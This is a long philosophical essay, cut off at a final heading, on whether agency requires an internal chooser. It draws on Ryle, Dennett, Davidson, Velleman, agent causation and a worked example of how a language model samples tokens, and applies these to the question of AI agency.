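# Whether agency requires an internal chooser, and what follows for AI systems

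## The question and the ideas it depends on

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, rather than merely be moved or produce effects. Someone who raises a hand to greet a friend exercises agency, but someone whose hand rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain does not, though the movement may look the same. Wong uses this example in *Interrogating artificial agency* and separates two questions it raises: which behaviours are actions, and whether a system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly asked the first question, and about healthy adult humans, whose agency hardly anyone doubts. With an infant, a bacterium or a machine, one must ask the second question first.

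Language models have made that prior question pressing. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on language models. People ask these systems to pick, rank and recommend things, and the systems produce answers. One way to find out whether an agent produced an answer is to look inside the system for whatever did the choosing.

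### The absent-chooser argument and the parity reply

Many who look inside a language model find nothing that fits the description. The absent-chooser argument starts from there:

1. A system is an agent only if something inside it chooses what it does.
2. Inside a language model there is only a computation that yields probabilities, followed by a random draw.
3. Neither the computation nor the draw chooses anything.
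4. Therefore a language model is not an agent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting at least one of them, as anyone who thinks language models are agents must do. Premise 3 is easy to leave unstated because it seems obvious. Premise 1 draws on an intuition people have about themselves. *big bots dont cry* (2025), a post on a blog about computational complexity, grants that memory, perception and reasoning are computational, but adds "a 'soul' for the lack of a better name" to explain human agency and free will.

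In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) makes a similar argument in a scholarly setting. He holds that agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, "a moment of conscious decision" and ultimately responsibility. He says that AI systems get their intentions from outside and behave deterministically, and that ChatGPT's answers vary because its developers built in randomness.

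The parity reply turns the same inspection on people:

1. Inside a human brain there are only cells exchanging signals, and no single thing among them does the choosing.
2. Humans are agents all the same.
3. Therefore the absence of an internal chooser cannot rule out agency.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if free will required a homunculus, an imagined little person in the head who does the deciding, AI systems would be unlikely to have it, but so would humans. The point also applies to agency, because the paper counts intentional agency among the conditions of free will, so anyone who has free will without a homunculus also has agency without one. Homunculi also explain very little. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) compares them to the theory that a clock can work only if it has a smaller clock inside.

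The reply is an objection only to the premise that agents need an inner chooser. It leaves open whether language models are agents, since things that are not agents, such as toasters, also lack an inner chooser. The reply also depends on an empirical claim about brains.

### How a language model produces text

Premise 2 is a claim about engineering, and it is roughly right about how the system produces text. Text enters the system as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which one standard method splits into "high" and "est". A program converts the tokens into lists of numbers and sends them through the network once. This forward pass is a long series of arithmetical operations that use the network's parameters, which are numbers set by training that stay the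 same from one pass to the next. The pass ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary.

A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to one. A separate routine then samples one token, drawing it at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. The longer text goes through the network again, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

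Suppose that a user has asked an assistant to pick a drink, that the reply so far reads "I would have the", and that the vocabulary holds only three tokens. (Real ones hold many thousands.)

| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0 to 0.665 |
| coffee | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.665 to 0.910 |
| water | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.910 to 1 |

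The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.71. That falls in the range for coffee, so the reply continues with "coffee". If the same request comes in again and the number is 0.30, the reply continues with "tea". Over many runs, about two in three replies would continue with "tea".

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) lists the usual ways engineers adjust the draw. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is tea. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the system doubles the scores before applying softmax, which raises the probability of tea to 0.867. Top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most probable tokens, so k = 2 excludes water. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, that set is again tea and coffee, whose probabilities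 add up to 0.910.

The scores come from training. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that this produces a base model that is not yet much use for specific applications. Post-training uses further data, and often rewards for good answers, to shape the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. This changes the network's parameters, but nobody adds a module for making decisions.

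The products that companies sell as AI agents have one more layer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe them as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that composes the prompt, calls the model and processes the output. If the output is a request to search the web or run a program, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop can run many times without a person stepping in. People sometimes call the whole assembly a "large language model" too, but *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) points out that it is strictly an application built around one.

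This process has two candidates for a chooser, and neither is satisfactory. The first is the forward pass, but it ends in a list that still contains tea, coffee and water, so no drink has been chosen yet. The same text yields the same list, apart from rounding errors. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* when they asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They took the choice probabilities directly from the distribution over the first token, without repeated sampling.

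The random draw does select a drink, but the routine that performs it doesn't use the tokens' meanings. Given 0.71 and a different list, it would return whatever token lies at that point. Keshet uses this as part of an argument against the agency of language models. The draw can't matter much, though, because greedy decoding removes it and the assistant still answers.

Considering the two parts separately also hides how they work together. The scores reflect what the network has learned about drinks and the user's request. If tea had scored 0.98, the draw would hardly have mattered. Whether this combined process counts as choosing depends on what a chooser has to be.

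### Three requirements behind the word "chooser"

On the strictest reading, an agent must contain a single component that makes its choices and that one could in principle point to. This is the component requirement. The absent-chooser argument depends on it, because failing to find such a component shows that there is no agent only if every agent must have one.

A weaker condition, the organisation requirement, is that an agent must have states that together produce its decisions, though no single state decides. The causal theory of action, which holds that a movement is an action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way, fits this requirement. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) also fits it. The paper describes agency as a profile of seven coordinated capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning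 and autonomy. It treats decision-making as the system's capacity to select and initiate behaviour by its expected value or other criteria, which does not imply that a special part of the system does this.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a concrete software example, the "language agents" that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Files record each agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary English, and a program feeds the important memories to a language model, which generates a plan for the next day. Anyone can open the file and find the plan, but the file does nothing until the model processes it, and without the file the model has no record of what this particular agent was doing.

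The behaviour requirement is the most permissive. Under it, any system that behaves in the right way is an agent, whatever goes on inside it. Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, can serve as a behavioural test of agency. So can Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

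How far the absent-chooser argument succeeds depends on which of these requirements we adopt. If an agent needs a deciding component, the argument works against language models, and it works equally well against people if brains turn out to have no such component. If an agent needs a certain organisation, failing to find a chooser doesn't show that a system isn't an agent, and the sceptic has to show that language models lack an organisation that humans have. If behaviour is enough, there is no need to look for a chooser inside the system. Brain recordings can test whether humans have a deciding component, while studies of a network's internal workings bear on its organisation. Behavioural experiments provide evidence about what systems do.

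Wong thinks that neither inner structure nor behaviour is enough on its own to decide whether a system is an agent. People who start from structure tend to assume that only a human or animal structure will qualify, while those who start from behaviour attribute agency too widely, since people readily see it even in moving geometric shapes. Wong adds that if a system met strict behavioural criteria but turned out to have no plausible inner basis for meeting them, people would surely stop calling it an agent. Someone who holds the behaviour requirement has to deny this or explain why those people would be mistaken.

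### Kinds of agency, and three things that agency is not

*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that the philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed three levels of agency at a symposium in Montreal in May 2026. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour that adapts to the surroundings. Intentional agency is guided by beliefs (how the agent takes things to be) and desires or goals (how it wants them to be). Reflective agency, which Sebo calls "rational", adds the ability to examine one's beliefs and desires and revise them in response to reasons.

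A sponge larva is an example of minimal agency. It has only a precursor of a nervous system, yet it swims toward light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is an agent, and they also count a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. A grain of sand in the same current as the larva is not an agent, even if it follows the same path. We ascribe intentional agency to a woman who buys an opera ticket because she likes Handel and believes that the house is putting on *Orlando*. If she then asks herself whether the price is justified and changes her mind, her agency is reflective.

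Researchers disagree about where language models fall on this scale, including whether they reach its lowest level. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* attributes a minimal goal, accurate text prediction, to sufficiently complex models because doing so helps to predict their behaviour. Dung rates ChatGPT lower on autonomy because the system starts only when someone prompts it. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium because people specified their objectives in advance. So the disagreement is partly about whether a goal must originate in the system that pursues it.

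None of these kinds of agency is the same as consciousness, free will or moral responsibility, and it is a mistake to treat an argument about one as an argument about another.

The question depends partly on whether acting requires consciousness. Bacteria move toward nutrients and away from harmful substances, and Formosa and colleagues count this as purposeful behaviour without awareness. Rehak's list of what agency implies, by contrast, includes a moment of conscious decision. Anyone who adopts this list can conclude that chatbots do not act because they are not conscious, without having argued that acting requires consciousness. More demanding kinds of action may require it. Dung's account does not presuppose consciousness, though he concedes that whether intentional agency requires it is an open question.

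Free will requires more than agency. According to *Can AI systems have free will?*, a system needs intentional agency, alternative possibilities to choose from, and causal control over its actions. Rehak overlooks this difference when he counts deterministic behaviour against agency, inferring that a system did not act because its program fixed the output in advance. Fixed outputs may well threaten free will. But as Dung notes, we can sometimes understand a chess program better by ascribing to it the goal of capturing the opponent's queen. That remains true even if every move follows strictly from the position on the board.

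With moral responsibility, people often slip in the other direction, from "the system pursued a goal" to "the system is to blame". Rehak worries that talk of AI agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build and deploy them. The worry is reasonable, but we can call a system an agent and still hold its operator responsible. A bear that steals food from campers acts with a purpose, but nobody holds it morally responsible, as Formosa and colleagues observe.

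### An open dispute

Specialists still disagree about what agency requires. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros 2024, revised March 2026) judges the status of language models from their architecture. In May 2026, a panel at the Montreal symposium discussed whether observed behaviour is enough to establish agency or whether one needs access to a system's internal states. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies human-AI interaction, answered that neither is enough, because natural beings have an internal source of purpose while artefacts get theirs from outside. Barandiaran told the same panel that agents actively maintain themselves and that outcomes matter to them, and he suggested that current AI is intelligence without agency. In an earlier session, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions at all. Dominic Martin, an ethicist,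 said that agency requires representations, motivational states such as goals, and the capacity to act on both, which he thought was less demanding than people often assume.

The sceptics in Facal's summaries object that the system's goals come from outside, that it has no beliefs, or that nothing in it maintains itself. None of them objects that it lacks a deciding component. Sebo cautions against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, since biology and upbringing shape humans too. This partly answers the objection about goals, but not the other two, because humans do have beliefs and do keep themselves alive.

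## Philosophical arguments about whether someone inside must do the choosing

The idea that an agent needs an inner chooser comes from an old theory of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many early modern philosophers, including Descartes, Hobbes and Hume, held that an action differs from other events because a desire or an act of will caused it. An act of will comes first when a woman raises her arm to vote, but not when her arm goes up because someone tickles her in her sleep. On this view, to find out whether she acted, we have to know whether the right inner act came before the movement.

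### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle set out to demolish this theory in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Philosophers called the supposed inner acts volitions, and Ryle complained that nobody ever reports one. No one claims to have performed five quick and easy volitions before lunch. Ask a believer how many acts of will it takes to recite "Little Miss Muffet" backwards and he struggles to answer, although volitions are supposed to be conscious. This is suggestive at best, since people may simply lack the vocabulary for what goes on in them. Ryle's regress is a better argument:

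1. An act, whether bodily or mental, is voluntary only if an earlier volition produced it.
2. A volition is itself a mental act, so it is either voluntary or involuntary.
3. Suppose it is involuntary. Then I cannot help willing to pull the trigger, and it is absurd to call my pulling it voluntary.
4. Suppose it is voluntary. Then an earlier volition produced it, a still earlier one produced that, and so on without end.

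Ryle considers the reply that "voluntary" and "involuntary" don't apply to volitions at all. He answers that "virtuous" and "wicked" would then not apply to them either, which would embarrass moralists who base praise and blame on volitions. This hardly refutes the reply, since perhaps a volition can make a movement voluntary without being voluntary itself, just as a signature can make a contract binding without being a contract. But anyone who says this accepts that a voluntary action can begin with something nobody chose, and it is then unclear why the action could not begin with an ordinary desire.

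Replacing volitions with choices between options doesn't help either. Ryle points out that most voluntary actions don't settle any indecision, and that people often choose to do something and then fail to do it. Choosing can also be voluntary, so it would require a prior choice to choose, and the regress starts again.

The same reasoning causes trouble for the first premise of the absent-chooser argument, that a system is an agent only if something inside it chooses. If the thing inside must itself be an agent, it needs a chooser inside it too, and so on without end. If it can choose without containing a chooser, the sceptic has to explain why a whole person or machine could not do the same.

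### Dividing the decider into simpler parts

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett answered the homunculus problem by allowing inner agents, provided each does less than the whole person. An inner decider with all the person's abilities explains nothing, but a team of more limited agents explains something, and we can then explain each of those agents by a team of still more limited ones.

Suppose someone is choosing between two flats. One part of her mind recalls what each flat is like, another estimates the commute, a third turns these into a score for each flat, and a fourth compares the scores. If the scores are binary numbers, the fourth part can go through them digit by digit from the left, stop at the first place where they differ, and report which number has the 1. Checking a single pair of digits requires no information about flats or numbers, so a few switches can do it. Nothing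 at that level makes a decision, and a mechanism has replaced the last homunculus. Dennett's series ends because the jobs get easier, whereas Ryle's regress goes on forever because every volition has the same job as the one it is supposed to explain.

This shows how a decision could come from parts that don't decide. It doesn't establish which arrangements of such parts amount to a decider, since a toaster can also be broken down into simple mechanisms. It also leaves open where one decider stops and another begins. If a couple divide the flat-hunting between them, the same four tasks get done, but we would hesitate to say that a single agent chose. Dennett would ask whether treating the whole as a rational agent helps to predict it, an approach he calls the intentional stance. People who believe that choosing has to be conscious will object that breaking the decision into parts leaves out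 what they wanted explained.

Still, if Dennett is right, anything that decides is made, at some level, of parts that don't decide. We should then expect neither the forward pass nor the random draw to choose anything, whether or not a language model is an agent. On this view, agency depends on how the parts work together, so anything with the right organisation would be an agent.

### Reasons as causes

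Donald Davidson gave the modern causal theory of action its classic statement in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). The theory does not use volitions to explain action. Davidson says that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire, a moral view or a passing whim, and believes that what they are doing is of that kind. He calls this attitude and belief together a primary reason, and says that it causes the action.

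Davidson argued that the reasons for which someone acts cause the action, as well as making sense of it. Suppose a cook wants to improve the taste of a stew and believes that sage will do it. He might still add the sage only because he thinks it is parsley, or because someone joggles his hand. He would then have a reason for adding sage, and would add it, but not for that reason. Davidson saw no good way to explain what it is to act because of a reason except by causation. He did not think the cook must deliberate, only that he must have attitudes from which he could have reasoned his way to adding sage.

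This picture of action alarmed some philosophers. A. I. Melden objected that a person whose desires cause his conduct is a "helpless victim" of what goes on in him. Davidson traced the worry to the assumption that every cause needs someone to do the causing. If my action has a cause, we then ask who caused it, and if I did, there is a regress, while if I did not, I am a victim. Davidson replied, "Some causes have no agents." Wanting a better stew is a state the cook is in, and it can move him without his first performing an act of wanting. This avoids Ryle's regress because the chain starts with a state rather than an act.

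But the theory has a serious difficulty, and Davidson gave the best-known example of it. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief would make sense of letting go, and they caused him to let go, yet he did not do it intentionally and, as Davidson notes, may never have chosen to.

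Adding a further desire, to loosen his hold, would not help, because that desire could also make the climber nervous enough to let go. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. In other cases, the deviation occurs outside the agent. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a gunman's bullet misses widely, but the noise panics some wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. Requiring events to go roughly according to plan might rule out this case. The climber's case is harder, because the deviation occurs between his attitudes and the movement of his hands. Davidson said he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action, and could say only that they must do so "in the right way".

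Causal theorists prefer to say that the climber on the rope lacked control, rather than that he himself was missing. John Bishop developed this reply in *Natural Agency* (1989), where he required the movement to stay sensitive to the content of the intention. A man who lets go on purpose can stop halfway if his partner finds a foothold, but a man whose hands are shaking cannot. This condition seems to handle the climber's case. Clarke observes in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”* that it is contested whether any such condition rules out every deviant chain without implicitly relying on the notion of an agent.

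If the causal theory is correct, then to act, a system needs states that work as beliefs and desires, and these must cause its behavior in a controlled way, but it doesn't need an internal chooser. An output that serves one of the system's goals, or even results from that goal, may still not be an action. To call it an action, we would also have to know that the output would have changed to suit a different goal.

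### Velleman and the disappearing agent

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), David Velleman argued that the standard story of action leaves out the agent, even when the causal chain is well-behaved. In that story, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the body to move. The person is only the place where these events occur, and "nobody—that is, no person—does anything". Velleman's trouble finding an agent among the workings of the mind resembles the trouble philosophers have finding a mind among the workings of the body.

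Velleman illustrates this by imagining that he meets an old friend to clear up a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies grow sharper, and the two part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened over the preceding weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his words sharper. So his desires caused a decision, which caused what he said. Although nothing went wrong in the way it did with the climber, and he wasn't under any compulsion, he might still say that his resentment was speaking, and not he.

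This example has limited force against the standard story because, as Clarke points out, Velleman concedes that the story gives sufficient conditions for action. The man in the quarrel did act, but his action fell short of "human action par excellence", the kind in which a person is fully behind what he does.

Velleman starts from what we ordinarily credit an agent with doing, which is reviewing her motives and siding with some of them. He argues that something in the mind must do these things, and that it cannot be an ordinary desire, because she can review and reject any ordinary desire. His candidate is the desire to act in accordance with reasons, where a reason is a consideration in light of which the action makes sense to the person performing it. She cannot assess this desire from outside, because assessing it means asking whether there is reason to go along with it, and in asking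 that she is already moved by it. If she lost the desire altogether, nobody would be left to do the reviewing. Velleman therefore calls it "functionally identical" to the agent. On his account, her choosing consists in this desire adding its force, when she acts, to the motives that have the better reasons behind them.

In the quarrel, Velleman's resentment caused the break without this desire playing any part. If he had noticed the resolution forming and concluded that ending the friendship made sense, the desire would have reinforced the resolution, and the break would have been his own doing.

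Among views that avoid special powers, Velleman's comes closest to supplying an internal chooser. It gives the agent's role to a desire to act for reasons, a state that one could in principle look for. This desire is not a homunculus, because it doesn't think about the options and only gives force to the outcome of thinking about them. But it has to be something no agent can lack, and it also has to settle which motive wins. A desire to act for *some* reason plausibly meets the first requirement, but it won't settle a choice between two motives when both have reasons in their favour. A desire to act for the *best* reasons would settle it, but people can lose that desire, through despair or laziness, and go on acting.

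Harry Frankfurt had earlier explained agency through a person's attitudes to her own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. If he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt says, he is a bystander to the force that moves him. When someone wants to be moved by the desire that moves her, she identifies with it, and the action is fully hers. Gary Watson replied that the second desire is just another desire. The addict may feel as detached from it as from the first, and appealing to a third desire starts a regress much like Ryle's.

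Michael Bratman answers by appealing to plans and policies, including policies about how much weight to give one's own desires. Someone might have a policy of never acting on resentment. Bratman thinks such a policy can represent the person's own standpoint because it ties together her conduct over months and years, which a passing desire, even a higher-order one, does not do.

Wallace, in *Agency*, describes proposals of this kind as making part of the mind stand in for the agent. He thinks they need to explain both how a system of mental states could amount to an ability to choose and why the system's workings count as something the agent does, but usually explain only the first. He still wants a reduction, one that covers the agent as well as her abilities. His objection has some force against Velleman, who says that a motive plays the agent's role and who therefore has to show that playing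 the role is enough.

All three views require a system to have a state or structure with a particular function, whatever the system is made of. The functions are demanding. A cat stalking a bird has no policy about its desires, and presumably no view about whether its hunting makes sense, yet it acts. So a machine without such a state or structure might still have agency, though not reflective agency.

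### Agents as causes in their own right

Agent causation is a more drastic remedy. Roderick Chisholm took an example from Aristotle in which a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff, and a man moves the hand. Events in the man's brain cause his hand to move, and Chisholm held that the man causes some of those events directly, without a further event such as his wanting something. This ends Ryle's regress because the series begins with a person rather than another act.

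In Timothy O'Connor's version, an action is itself an agent's causing of something. To decide is to cause oneself to have an intention, so the agent need not do anything further to produce the decision. Helen Steward extends the approach to other animals. She thinks that a creature that moves its body settles matters that were open until then, and that we cannot analyse this settling as one event in the creature causing another.

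We often speak of things as causes, so the proposal is less odd than it sounds. We say that water dissolves sugar and that wrecking balls knock down walls. Clarke uses these examples to show that both sides can accept that agents cause things. Philosophers who favour events hold that a thing causes an event when some event involving that thing causes it. On their view, the ball knocked down the wall because its swinging into the wall did. The dispute is over whether a person's causing something always comes down to causation by events in this way or is sometimes fundamental.

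Clarke doubts that thinking about agency can settle whether causation by things, rather than events, is fundamental. If it is fundamental everywhere, we could object that explaining dissolving by events leaves out the solvent, just as people object that explaining action by events leaves out the agent. If it is fundamental only in agents, then they are a remarkable exception to how causes work in the rest of nature, and we would need a strong argument for accepting that.

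C. D. Broad raised an older objection about timing. Suppose a man sits in a chair all morning and raises his arm at ten o'clock. If the cause is simply the man, who was there all morning, what explains why his arm went up at ten? If the explanation is some change in him at ten, such as his noticing the time, then that change, rather than the man, seems to be the cause. Agent causalists can reply that he exercised his power at ten and had a reason for doing so, but they must then explain why his exercising it isn't itself an event that causes his arm to rise.

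Agent-causal theories give little support to the idea that agency requires an inner component, because the cause that Chisholm, O'Connor and Steward have in mind is the whole person or animal, not a part of one. Chisholm later considered the possibility that a person might be something microscopic in the brain, but this view has not been widely adopted. Under agent causation, an agent must be a substance, roughly a thing that persists through changes and has properties, with its own power to start things happening. A computer is a substance in a loose sense, as is a wrecking ball. If all substances have fundamental causal power, the theory sets no special requirement for machines. If only agents have it, we need a way to tell which things are agents. Inspecting the parts would not help unless the power made them behave in ways that the laws governing those parts don't predict.

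### Undetermined decisions

Derk Pereboom makes a narrower argument of the same name about free will. It targets the view that free decisions are undetermined and caused only by events. Suppose someone's moral motives favour keeping a promise and her prudential motives favour breaking it just as strongly. The events leading up to her decision make it about 50 per cent likely that she will keep the promise, so they don't settle what she decides. On the view he is criticising, only those events are causally relevant, so Pereboom argues that nothing about her settles it either. She then lacks the control she would need to deserve blame or praise simply for what she did. He thinks only a fundamental agent cause could give her that control.

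Clarke answers that the agent settles whether she will keep her promise by deciding to keep it. Nothing beforehand fixed whether she would, and she had to do nothing more than decide. Pereboom might insist that if her causing something consists in events causing something, those events must settle the matter for her. Clarke denies this because the same events could have occurred without the decision. On Clarke's view, her making the decision settles whether it occurs.

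This seems right but limited. The agent might have decided the other way even if everything had been the same up to that moment, and it is hard to see why the difference isn't luck. Clarke grants that this problem remains, and argues that it would remain even if the agent were a fundamental cause.

Both philosophers assume that the woman made a decision, so their exchange has only limited bearing on the random draw in a language model. If Clarke is right, chance at the last step doesn't by itself take a decision away from whoever makes it. But anyone who claims that a language model settles what to recommend must still show that it makes decisions at all, which Clarke's reply doesn't do.

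### Looking for the agent in the wrong place

Jennifer Hornsby thinks Velleman should never have begun his search. In *Agency and Alienation*, she argues that the standard story leaves out the agent from the start, because it treats an action as one more event in a flow of events, and that adding another mental state will not fix this. On her view, an action just is someone's doing something, so once we have picked out the action, we have normally picked out the agent too.

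Hornsby imagines a woman named Jane who receives a full account of the nerve impulses involved when a man moves his arm at will, with no mention of the man himself. Jane might understand perfectly how the arm came to rise and still not find the man's action of moving it among the impulses. Hornsby thinks no amount of neuroscience would help her, because the arm belongs to the man and not to anything inside his skull.

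Ryle called this kind of search a category mistake. His visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, the libraries and the offices, and then asks where the University is. He expects another building, but the University is the way everything he has seen is organised. The comparison doesn't fit Hornsby's view exactly, since a person isn't a way of organising neurons. But someone who goes through the parts and reports that the agent isn't among them may likewise have looked for the wrong kind of thing.

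Her own account begins with the capacities of the whole creature. A woman raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it and, in trying, exercises her capacity to raise it, so that it rises because she tries. This accounts for deviant chains. If a neuroscientist steps in after she tries and makes the arm go up, she hasn't exercised her capacity. The climber presumably has the capacity to let go of a rope, but he didn't exercise it when he lost his nerve and his grip loosened.

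Hornsby admits that the account is circular, because it explains acting by a capacity to act. This does little harm when we apply the account to people, since we know what it is for someone to be able to raise an arm. It is a real limitation when we apply it to an unfamiliar machine, because the account gives us no way to find out whether the machine has the relevant capacities or is merely a thing in which events occur. Hornsby's argument does weaken the absent-chooser argument, since it implies that we would find no agent among the inner events of anything, human or not. But it doesn't support the opposite conclusion, that the machine is an agent, because an action must still be done by a whole creature or something enough like one.

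### Whether the causes compete

Much of the dispute depends on the assumption that if mental states cause a movement, the agent doesn't. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, calls this the exclusion assumption and compares it with one in the philosophy of mind. Suppose you pick up a cup. We can say that you caused the movement, that your wanting the cup did, or that neurons firing in your motor cortex did. Philosophers of mind have long worried that if the neurons are enough to cause the movement, the wanting plays no causal role. The disappearing agent problem raises the same worry about an agent and the agent's mental states.

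The comparison is useful because the older debate has produced several answers, and Himmelreich thinks some of them have had too little attention in this one. The simplest is to reject the exclusion assumption and accept that all three causal claims can be true together. Another is that a cause should be proportionate to its effect, with neither too much detail nor too little. On one version of this idea, we should look for a difference-making cause, a state without which the action would not occur and with which it would still occur in similar circumstances. By this test, your wanting the cup made the difference to your picking it up, and the exact pattern of neurons firing did not. You would still have picked it up if slightly different neurons had fired while you wanted it, but you would have left it on the table if you hadn't wanted it.

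It is less clear how to apply the difference-making test to the agent. You were sitting at the table before you reached for the cup, so your presence alone doesn't make the difference between reaching and not reaching. This is another form of Broad's objection. A defender of agent causation will have to cite something more specific, such as your exercising a power, and Himmelreich is willing to count those who identify the agent with a system of such powers as agent causalists too. Anyone who is satisfied that states make the difference can apply the test to people and machines without first finding a chooser in either.

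## Philosophical arguments for attributing agency from behaviour

Causal theorists start with states inside an agent and use them to explain its movements, whereas Daniel Dennett started with behaviour. People predict one another well without knowing what is happening in each other's brains, and he based his account of what beliefs and desires are on this success.

### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the thing's physical state. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as an agent, works out what it should believe, given its situation, and what it should want, and predicts that it will do whatever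 is rational in light of both.

Predicting what people will do from their beliefs and desires takes much less work than predicting it from physical causes. If you throw a brick at a man's head, you can easily predict that he will duck, because he will see the brick and won't want it to hit him. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, points out that nobody could make the same prediction by tracing the light from the brick to the man's eye and the signals from there to his muscles. Predictions from beliefs and desires are somewhat less reliable, though, because people don't always do the rational thing.

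Dennett concluded in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) that any system we can predict and explain in this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". An intentional system acts on beliefs and desires, so it has intentional agency. If Dennett is right, the first premise of the absent-chooser argument is false, because we can establish from a system's behaviour that it is an agent, even if it has no internal chooser.

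### Patterns that are really there

A description can be useful without being true. Sailors, for example, navigate well by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. Beliefs and desires might be useful fictions of the same kind. Dennett addresses this possibility in *Real Patterns* by explaining when a pattern is really there.

Dennett's simplest example is a picture made of 900 dots, in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones along every row. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule takes far fewer, even if the printer has made some mistakes. If nine dots are the wrong colour, listing them adds only about 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to give the position of any one dot. If the dots were random, no description would be shorter than the full list. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the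 data is more efficient than listing every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

He then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. One could in principle arrange some ten trillion cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who knew only the rule could predict the grid perfectly, but would have to calculate trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who realised that the grid was playing chess could instead work out White's best move and predict that, and would often be right.

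We could inspect every cell of a Game of Life grid that plays chess and find no chooser, meaning nothing that prefers one move to another. If Dennett is right, the chess player is no less real, because treating the grid as a player lets us describe it far more briefly.

Even if behaviour is enough to attribute agency, there may not always be a fact about what an agent wants. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a third, Ella, differently. Each predicts her well overall and attributes his errors to noise, but they may disagree about something as serious as whether she will decide to kill herself. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact that settles which of them has described her real beliefs. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are structures in the brain, so at most one of the two interpretations would match the structures in Ella's. His view fits the intuition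 that what Ella intends seems to be a fact about her and not about the people predicting her, but it requires only that her brain have the right states, not that it contain a component that decides.

### The thermostat

A thermostat set to 65 degrees Fahrenheit closes a switch. We could explain this by saying that it perceived that the room was colder than 65, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. Explanations of this kind correctly predict what the thermostat does every time. If being predictable in this way makes something an agent, a thermostat is an agent, which most people find absurd.

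Dennett's wording gives him some grounds for excluding thermostats. *Can AI systems have free will?* quotes his requirement that a system be "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and there isn't much to predict about a thermostat. Jonathan Bennett offers a more definite test, the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to different stimuli, and probably no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers all of those behaviours and nothing else. The explanation that unites them is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A fox that digs out a vole, raids a dustbin and waits outside a henhouse seems to meet the condition. A thermostat does not, because one mechanism, such as a metal strip that bends as it cools, explains every case in which it "wants" heat.

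Bennett's test is attractive because it requires the intentional explanation to account for something that no lower-level explanation does. It also imposes a weak condition on what goes on inside. To apply the test, we have to know that no single mechanism produces the behaviour, and we may not be able to learn that from the behaviour alone.

Another response to the thermostat is to treat agency as a matter of degree. Dung accepts that a system is minimally goal-directed if it is predictable from the intentional stance, but treats goal-directedness as only one of five dimensions of agency, alongside autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. A pocket calculator lacks even minimal goal-directedness because it does not keep seeking or maintaining any state. A higher degree of goal-directedness requires a system to represent the value of different outcomes and which actions lead to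 them, and to select the action with the highest expected value. A rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit when it is no longer hungry does not meet this requirement. On such an account, saying that a thermostat has the lowest degree of goal-directedness implies little else about its agency.

### Definition or evidence

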